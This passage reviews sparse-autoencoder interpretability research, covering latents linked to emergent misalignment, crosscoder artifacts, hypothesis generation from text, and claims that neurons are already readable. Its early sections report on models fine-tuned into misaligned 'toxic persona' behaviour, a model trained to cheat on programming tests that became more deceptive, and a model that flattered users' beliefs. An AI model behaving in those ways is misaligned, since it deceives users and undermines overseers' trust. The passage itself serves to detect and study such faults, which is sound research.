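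OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that repaired misaligned models caused little misalignment when turned down in the original model, so OpenAI describes them as protective. However, a latent that restores ordinary assistant behaviour might override many kinds of fault, so this success is weak evidence about what caused the misalignment.

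### Early warning and retraining

The change in latent 10's activation separated all the misaligned models in the June study from all the aligned ones. Its average activation on a single question was often enough to separate them. The test was not independent, because the team had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models.

To test whether the latents could give early warning of misalignment, the team trained separate models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. Latent 10 became more active when only 5% was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. This shows that the latent is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but because each mixture produced a separate model, it doesn't show that the latent can predict when a particular model will become misaligned during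 training. Scores on a direct test for insecure code also rose before scores on the tests for broader misbehaviour.

A model trained to cheat on programming tests is a more convincing case. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it was more deceptive in further tests.

Retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After the health training, latent 10 became less active but did not return to its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

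This remedy doesn't require an SAE. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses an SAE more directly, penalising changes in latents at one layer during fine-tuning to prevent the misalignment from developing.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field, so that changes due only to the field would cancel out. They picked about 30 latents per model from those that changed most, choosing ones whose labels seemed related to misalignment or safety. They then steered the aligned models with these latents, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

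| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning column uses the results for individual fields. For Llama and Qwen, these are higher than the maximum that Vetter and colleagues report alongside their steering results.

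The strongest latent in Gemma 3 closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Turning down one Gemma 2 latent brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields. But turning down the latents that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, so a latent can produce the behaviour without being responsible for it in the fine-tuned model.

Reading the labels helped the team find latents that caused misalignment. For comparison, the team steered three of the models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the same pool of most-changed latents. On average, a random latent produced 0.06% to 0.2% misalignment at its best setting, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by label. The size of a latent's change did not predict how well it steered.

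Vetter and colleagues also tested where the personas come from. They searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages usually made the corresponding latent more active, but it did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material did produce it, at rates of up to 10.8%. A rise in a persona latent is therefore not enough to predict misalignment, and the format or wording of the training data must also matter.

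### Whether the explanation needed a dictionary

Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. An SAE was therefore not needed to find a direction that controls emergent misalignment, or to show that different models share one.

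Anthropic's persona vectors are also differences between averages. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method takes a plain-language description of a character trait and automatically extracts a direction for it. Researchers can then use the direction to monitor or suppress the trait. They have to name the trait first, but "evil" is an easy guess from an emergently misaligned model's answers.

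The two approaches are closely related. If Δᵢ is the change in latent i's average activation after fine-tuning, and dᵢ is its direction, then

mean(h after) − mean(h before) = Σ Δᵢ dᵢ + change in the mean error term

The list of changed latents thus breaks the difference between the two models into separate items, apart from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. This is useful because fine-tuning changes many things at once, and a single difference vector mixes them together. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the latents with the largest changes had no evident connection with alignment and concerned matters such as the structure of a conversation. Contrasting good and bad answers to the same question removes some of these unrelated differences, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which builds its direction from 50 such pairs, warns that the direction may still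 encode differences in content or style.

The SAE was useful mainly for suggesting what the direction means. It linked the misbehaviour to villains and sarcastic advisers in pre-training text, and it separated several characters that a single vector would have combined. A researcher might have arrived at the same label without an SAE, by searching pre-training text for passages whose activations lie along a difference vector. Wang's team says, from experience rather than a measured comparison, that it made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods.

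The best evidence for the dictionary comes from a version of the search that ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without using the 44 test questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. Someone reading the first hundred labels could have found them without knowing how the model misbehaved elsewhere, but would still have needed steering and a suitable test to show that they mattered. Wang and colleagues consider their case relatively easy because the fault was known and prominent and the fine-tuning was brief.

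### Crosscoders and false differences

An SAE trained only on the base model has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates. A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced for this purpose in 2024, avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single code f, but gives every latent two directions:

ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

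ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If a latent's base direction has zero length, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model and appears to be unique to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that such latents are often not unique to the chat model, because the L1 penalty alone can reduce the base direction to zero. The penalty for each latent is its activation times the combined length of its two directions.

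Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a weak contribution to zero. Suppose both models represent a feature along the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With λ at 0.6, the loss is lowest when the lengths are 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the feature ends up in the error term.

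Latent decoupling is a different fault, in which the crosscoder divides a shared feature between two latents. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 at an activation of 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3, although the base direction has a length of zero. They repeat the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the error term to tell which fault has occurred.

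The L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 latents that appeared unique to the chat model, but most of them were not. The fix was to train with BatchTopK instead. It has no penalty on length, and two latents use twice as much of its budget as one. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder were genuine, including latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

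The team also tested whether these latents affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations, running the rest of the chat model on the result, and measuring how far the predictions remained from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens scored, the half of the BatchTopK latents ranked most chat-specific by length closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important latents.

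The dictionary doesn't capture some of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the error term accounted for at least as much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour as the reconstruction did. A crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. OpenAI's explanation depends on this distinction because OpenAI claims that the personas existed before fine-tuning. The best evidence for that claim is still that latents learned from the base model can cause the misalignment.

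### Choosing latents by attribution

In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their method can miss important latents (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). The method starts with the latents whose activity changes most, but these need not cause the behaviour. It also requires a second, closely related model without the fault.

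Their alternative uses one model that sometimes behaves badly. They collect a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each latent's direction contributed to each answer:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation on a token of the prompt, ā is an average activation, and g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer. If the gradient along d is −0.5 and the activation is 2 above average in that direction, δ is 1, so setting the activation back to average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the answer less likely. The researchers average δ over the prompt and subtract the result for the good answer from the result for the bad one. δ is an approximation, and it is less accurate where the gradient changes quickly.

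They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. It activates on heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". This complicates the earlier account, because the strongest latent for misalignment now represented inflammatory rhetoric in general rather than a villainous character.

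The formula uses only the directions in the SAE's dictionary, not its encoder. The SAE therefore supplies about 2 million labelled directions to test, and the calculation would work for directions from any other source. A researcher could also compute a difference vector from the paired answers, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare the latents they select only with other latents.

### Models with sparse weights

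OpenAI was also pursuing an approach that needs no dictionary. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025) describes language models trained to have far fewer connections than usual. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains how the team studies them. For each simple task, the team removes every part of the model that the task doesn't need, by fixing that part at its average value, and then examines the small circuit that remains. Many of these circuits are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. They consist of the model's own neurons and connections, so there is no reconstruction and no error term.

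The drawback is that the circuit explains a specially trained model, not GPT-4o. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is hard. One of the researchers, introducing the paper online, called such models extremely expensive and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever pre-train frontier models this way. The team has preliminary results on using the method to explain ordinary models. Outside OpenAI, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, extended the analysis from circuits for particular tasks to single weights.

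It is unclear how much OpenAI still relies on SAEs in 2026. In January, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described using reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond to a model's answers. This method uses conversation text and could find a fault before anyone has a test for it, which the persona study did not attempt. It doesn't explain what happens inside the model, so OpenAI could use it alongside SAEs, and its publication doesn't show that OpenAI has abandoned them.

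## Finding patterns nobody specified in advance

Wang's team at OpenAI knew that its models misbehaved and used an SAE to find what the instances of misbehaviour had in common. In *Position*, presented at ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are best suited to searches of this kind. They divide tasks by whether the investigator can name the relevant concept at the start. Someone who wants to detect mentions of dogs, or to make a model flatter its users less, already has the concept and needs a method that acts on it, whereas someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline needs a method that finds the concept.

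Most of the negative results come from studies that began with a concept the researchers had chosen. These include Kantamneni's 113 classification tasks, the AxBench tests and the failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Peng and colleagues contrast them with work that finds unknown concepts, such as a method for generating hypotheses about text and Anthropic's tracing of rhymes and sums. By "unknown" they mean that the investigator could not have named the concept in advance as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. A researcher understands surprise, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

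Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, which gives a probe on the activation an advantage. But an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts before anyone asks a question, and neither a probe nor a prompt does. Second, mistakes do less harm in a search for hypotheses. If a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests, an SAE probe will miss them too. An investigator looking for hypotheses can take the label "protests", have a person or a language model check every headline for it, and test the idea without the latent.

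That check protects only against false leads. If absorption stops a latent from firing on some of the cases it should cover, or the dictionary has no latent for the relevant property, the right hypothesis may never appear, and no later test will recover it.

### From headlines to hypotheses

The method for generating hypotheses comes from some of the same people. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, call it HypotheSAEs. One of their datasets comes from the website Upworthy, which showed each reader one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and recorded how often people clicked. The researchers looked for properties of headlines that predict clicks:

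1. They turned each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model that represents the whole text, and trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings. An SAE with roughly a thousand latents was enough, because it had to cover only one kind of text.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts clicks from the latents, with an L1 penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They adjusted the penalty until exactly 20 latents remained.
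3. GPT-4o read ten texts that activated a latent strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and wrote down what distinguished them. It did this three times, and the researchers kept the label that worked best on 200 sampled texts.
4. GPT-4o-mini marked every held-out headline for each of the 20 written concepts. A second regression used only these marks. A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 hypotheses.

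The SAE plays no part in the last step, so a latent with a misleading label will usually fail there. Movva and colleagues also prove a result about how much a label can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. For a latent Z and a written concept C,

|S(C) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[C absent], Pr[Z inactive])

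Precision is how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the latent fires. If both are 0.9, and the concept and the latent are each absent from 95% of texts, the latent's difference and its label's difference can be at most about 0.105 apart. If the latent's difference is 0.30, its label's difference is then at least 0.195. The bound explains why accurate labels matter, but it is loose for effects of realistic size. With a precision of 0.8, it allows a gap of at least 0.2, which is larger than the difference for 14 of the 15 significant headline hypotheses, so the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from the held-out test.

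The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts by topic, NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each dataset:

| Method | Significant: headlines | Significant: restaurant reviews | Significant: speeches in Congress | Cost on the speeches |
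|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for the best alternative. Movva and colleagues allowed each rival method up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own, so the budgets don't explain the result. Even with that allowance, NLParam and HypoGeniC could use at most 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because they run a language model on every training example, while HypotheSAEs uses one only to write and check labels.

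Peng and colleagues also tested the SAE's contribution more directly. When they skipped the SAE and selected embedding dimensions instead, the hypotheses were worse.

The number of significant hypotheses reflects how many patterns a method finds more than how well each one predicts. Headlines that mentioned surprise got more clicks and those with a question for the reader got fewer, but no significant headline hypothesis had an AUROC above 0.58 alone. All 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as that the reviewer was disappointed, nearly restate the rating.

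Movva and colleagues also checked whether the hypotheses added anything to earlier research, in which economists had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 still predicted party when the regression controlled for the phrases. For example, the earlier list included "oil companies", which doesn't show whether the speaker was for or against them. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticises the oil industry.

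These patterns are still correlations. Upworthy's random assignment can show that one headline caused more clicks than another, but not which of its properties did. A pattern can also reverse between groups. If a phrase predicts one party in speeches about taxes and the other in speeches about defence, a search over all the speeches may miss it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by changing the selection step to account for properties the researcher supplies.

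Researchers can also test every latent for a connection to an outcome, instead of choosing a few to label. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes this for economics, using an SAE trained on other text so that the candidate concepts are fixed in advance. Researchers then have to correct for the number of tests, since 10,000 latents with no real connection to the outcome would produce about 500 false positives at the usual 5% level.

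### A question mark and other flaws in datasets

The same kind of search can expose mistakes in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless prompts in their early data included questions, because one of the latents that best separated the two sets appeared to respond to question marks. They also found and removed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

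The team doubted it would have noticed the questions with only a linear probe, unless it had read the data by hand. The correction also helped the linear probe, which could have learned to detect questions if trained on the flawed data. The probing scores therefore understate what the SAE contributed to the project.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws and then checked whether they had needed an SAE to find them. One of their datasets contains text by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. That difference has nothing to do with who wrote them.

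To find the same flaw without an SAE, they ran the task's ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. A probe scores every token, so an investigator can read the highest-scoring ones, just as one would to label a latent, and in this case they were punctuation.

However, a probe has only one direction, which may combine several cues. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.8 to violent language and 0.6 to question marks. If both cues are equally strong where they occur, tokens with violent language will fill the top of the list and the question marks may go unnoticed. An SAE lists the two cues separately. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and the convenience of ready-made labels on Neuronpedia. The labels still need checking, because one latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had a label about the names of researchers.

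Their other example concerns wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with CoLA's label did look ungrammatical. The logistic regression probe also identified such sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's on 25% of them. In the original study of CoLA, human judges had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% may be errors by the models.

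On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the latent did better than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A probe with many weights can learn to reproduce wrong labels more easily than a single latent can. But all three had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where CoLA was right. For example, if it was correct on half of the disputed sentences and 75% overall, it was wrong on about one in six of the others. The latent is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but not accurate enough to replace them.

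### Comparing what models write

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of inspection into a general toolkit. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value that each latent of a public Goodfire SAE reaches in the document. This describes every document by about 61,000 labelled properties. The method works on any text, including answers from a model whose internal activity outsiders cannot see.

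The researchers compare two collections of documents by calculating, for each latent, the share of documents in which it fires in each collection, and subtracting one share from the other. They relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences and have a language model summarise these as at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks every response for each proposed property. In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts, the judge detected Grok-4 clarifying ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and inviting further interaction 46 points more often.

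The alternative is to ask a language model directly how pairs of responses differ, and then have it summarise or group its descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE's hypotheses identified larger differences on average, and that the direct method used two to eight times as many tokens, assuming the SAE had already been trained. The difference in token use is greatest with many models, because the SAE processes each response once, while the direct method has to reread the responses for every new comparison. The SAE's hypotheses also held up more often when one model was compared with many, but the methods were about equally reliable in simpler comparisons.

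In another test, the team looked for properties that occur together unexpectedly. It measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of documents that contain each property, and p(i, j) is the share that contains both. The measure is 0 for unrelated properties and 1 for properties that always occur together. If each property appears in 1% of documents and both appear in 0.8%, the measure is about 0.91. The team kept pairs with a high value whose labels had little in common, to exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

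Jiang and colleagues tested the method by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the artificial texts combined Croatian with many emojis. The SAE recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them on some runs and missed them on others, depending on the order of the texts.

The SAE method's advantage over asking a language model directly shrank when other researchers improved the language-model baseline. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on how well their findings generalise and how interesting and abstract they are. The improved baseline performed about as well as the SAE method and usually described more abstract differences. Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the correction came from within the same circle of researchers. SAEs may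 still be cheaper for large collections, and an investigator who wants specific differences may prefer them. Jiang and colleagues had also noticed that their SAE tended to produce narrow properties, such as asking a clarifying question, while a language model produced broader ones, such as "flawed reasoning".

### A distinction drawn after the results

Peng and colleagues published their argument in June 2025, after the main negative results and both of their leading positive examples had appeared. One of those examples was their own method. The other, Anthropic's tracing, used transcoders and included no comparison with another way of generating hypotheses. The distinction was drawn from these results, so it fits them, and later results are a better test.

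Those results are mixed. The hidden behaviours in AuditBench are unknown concepts by Peng's definition, yet SAEs gave the agent little help and text-only methods did best. In Anthropic's auditing game, semantic search was a good alternative when investigators had the training data, and natural language autoencoders did better than SAEs when they didn't. In Kempf's study, another search for unknown differences, SAEs had no overall advantage. Rakuten's choice of SAE probes to detect personal data, a known concept, is an exception in the other direction. Peng and colleagues allow for such exceptions, citing Arad's steering results as one. They also accept that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could agree with them and still see no reason to invest more in SAEs.

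The distinction helps in deciding when to try an SAE, but it doesn't show that an SAE will beat the alternatives. A language model that reads the text and proposes hypotheses is now a strong baseline for discovery. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an SAE can screen a large collection for thousands of specific properties with little compute, including properties that a language model misses in a long list of documents.

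### Latents in models of biology

Language models have learned many of the words people use for patterns in text. They are less obviously a substitute for an SAE in biology, where a model trained on biological data may have learned patterns that nobody has described. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Goodfire trained BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Evo 2 with the Arc Institute, a research organisation that helped build the model. They report latents for the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene's transcript that cells keep and cut out), for sites where proteins attach to DNA, and for aspects of protein structure.

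The main paper on Evo 2, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* gives more specific support for the latents. It reports that SAE latents from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 tests based on human genome annotations. The checks in both papers compare latents with biology that scientists had already annotated, so they are not discoveries, but they support the labels and make it more plausible that an unfamiliar latent is worth investigating.

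Goodfire claims to have made a discovery by analysing Pleiades, Prima Mente's model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. It says the analysis showed that Pleiades relied on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire then built a simple classifier that used only fragment length, which had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). Adding types of biomarker that other researchers had already reported raised the AUROC to 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97).

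Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but the evidence is much weaker than that. The lower interval starts just above chance, and the two intervals overlap so much that the combined classifier may be no better than fragment length alone. Goodfire calls the study a pilot and says the classifiers generalised to an independent cohort of new patients, but no outside group appears to have replicated the finding. Goodfire also credits its interpretability methods in general, so even a confirmed biomarker would not by itself be a success for SAEs.

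### Describing texts and explaining a model

Peng's two positive examples involve different kinds of claim. HypotheSAEs uses latents from embeddings of headlines to describe the headlines themselves. If the hypothesis about surprise passes the held-out test, it doesn't matter how, or even whether, the embedding model represents surprise. The claim about rhymes is about what Claude computes, so the latent has to correspond to something Claude uses.

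Peng and colleagues think that investigators can easily check both hypotheses about data and hypotheses about a model's computation, the latter by seeing whether a proposed latent is active during the task. Activity alone doesn't establish a claim about computation, so Anthropic's researchers also changed latents and watched the output. A claim about data doesn't need this test, so most of the faults that make SAEs unreliable for explaining a model matter less in data analysis. For example, two SAEs that divide the same activations differently can each suggest a true hypothesis about the text, and even an SAE trained on a language model with random weights can detect particular words.

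Jiang's comparison of Grok-4 with other models uses latents from Llama, which only read the models' answers. The latents can show that Grok-4 asks for clarification more often, but not what happens inside Grok-4 when it does. Smith and colleagues likewise point out that a small model with an SAE can help clean the data for a probe on a larger model, because the investigator is studying "the properties of the data, not the model".

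A pattern in a model's training data can lead to an explanation of its behaviour. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 fine-tuning examples for Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts correlated with a latent for "hope" in the responses. These responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the examples. They also asked a language model to look for correlations, and it missed this one.

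The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts they had written. It used the phrase most reliably when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it for programming questions too. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase. The results from the new prompts and the comparison model are good evidence that Tulu 3 learned the habit from its fine-tuning data. The researchers used the latents to decide what to test, but the latents don't show how Tulu 3 recognises such a problem or what makes it produce the phrase. Finding that out would require studying the activations of Tulu 3 itself.

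## The claim that neurons are already readable

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, and a 2023 OpenAI study did a lot to support that view. OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%.

Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he claims that most neurons in modern language models each have one main function. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

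### Recursive generalisation

Under the superposition hypothesis, the features that share a neuron form a nearly arbitrary mixture. Cammarata thinks that a neuron instead starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step was reasonable.

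Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face doesn't activate the neuron, though it should if the neuron detected animal faces.

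Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which became the original example of superposition. In this circuit, a car feature appears to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there to save space, later neurons would have to recover it, and Cammarata says none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

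Cammarata's training experiments are better evidence than a new label for an existing neuron. When he changed InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had originally found almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, one would expect those in smaller networks to combine more unrelated things. He reports that they covered broader categories instead, with one neuron for many kinds of car. These results depend on his judgement of what counts as interpretable, and they concern image models.

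### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the activation x entering its layer:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If SiLU(g · x) is 3, the neuron's value is 6 when u · x is 2 and −6 when u · x is −2. A neuron can therefore take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately.

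In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure is for poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs.

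Cammarata warns that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In many of the cases where it seemed to be doing an unrelated job, the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only used earlier text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, though this is a weaker condition than having one job.

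### Writing labels and checking them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It describes how to write and test labels, but on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

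The team traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and clustered these patterns into "modes", or distinct jobs. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The team then checked the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection:** a language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
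- **Simulation:** a language model predicted the neuron's values token by token, where activations are strong. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
- **Synthesis:** from the description, a language model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the least demanding test, because random text contains few near misses. Its accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use, as with rare harmful prompts. If one passage in 100 activates the neuron and the 5% error rate applies to both kinds of passage, the judge would flag about five times as many passages wrongly as correctly. Synthesis confirms that the label names something that activates the neuron, but it can't reveal what else does. For example, one neuron in the paper responds to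 Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Text about Colorado could activate it very strongly without revealing the response to tornadoes. Simulation is the best of these tests, because a vague label would give poor predictions of the neuron's activation on individual tokens.

Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the essay. They report that a majority of neurons have either a single mode or one mode that matters far more than the rest, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

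### From 1.7% to 90%

It is tempting to read the two figures as progress from 1.7% to 90%, but they measure different things:

| Test | Model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A label captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata's new audit | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% of neurons |
| Cammarata's preliminary audit | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |

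A neuron can pass the newer test and fail the older one. Suppose a neuron activates at 4 on the 1% of tokens about the Titanic, 2 on the 9% about other voyages, and 0 on the rest. The label "the Titanic" fits all the strongest activations but captures only about 31% of the variance.

The new audit of GPT-2 XL is the most informative comparison because it keeps the model fixed, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come from better labels, a looser standard or both. With a random sample of 500, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Scoring the new labels by the 2023 method would show how much of the rise is due to each cause.

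Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. A sympathetic account in the newsletter Hyperdimensional unintentionally supports his worry. It describes an imagined neuron that fires on sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then explains that Italy makes all of them. An ingenious reader can find a common thread in many lists, and a list of strong activations can't show whether the neuron follows that thread. Testing this would require checking whether the neuron fires on other Italian products and ignores tiles from elsewhere.

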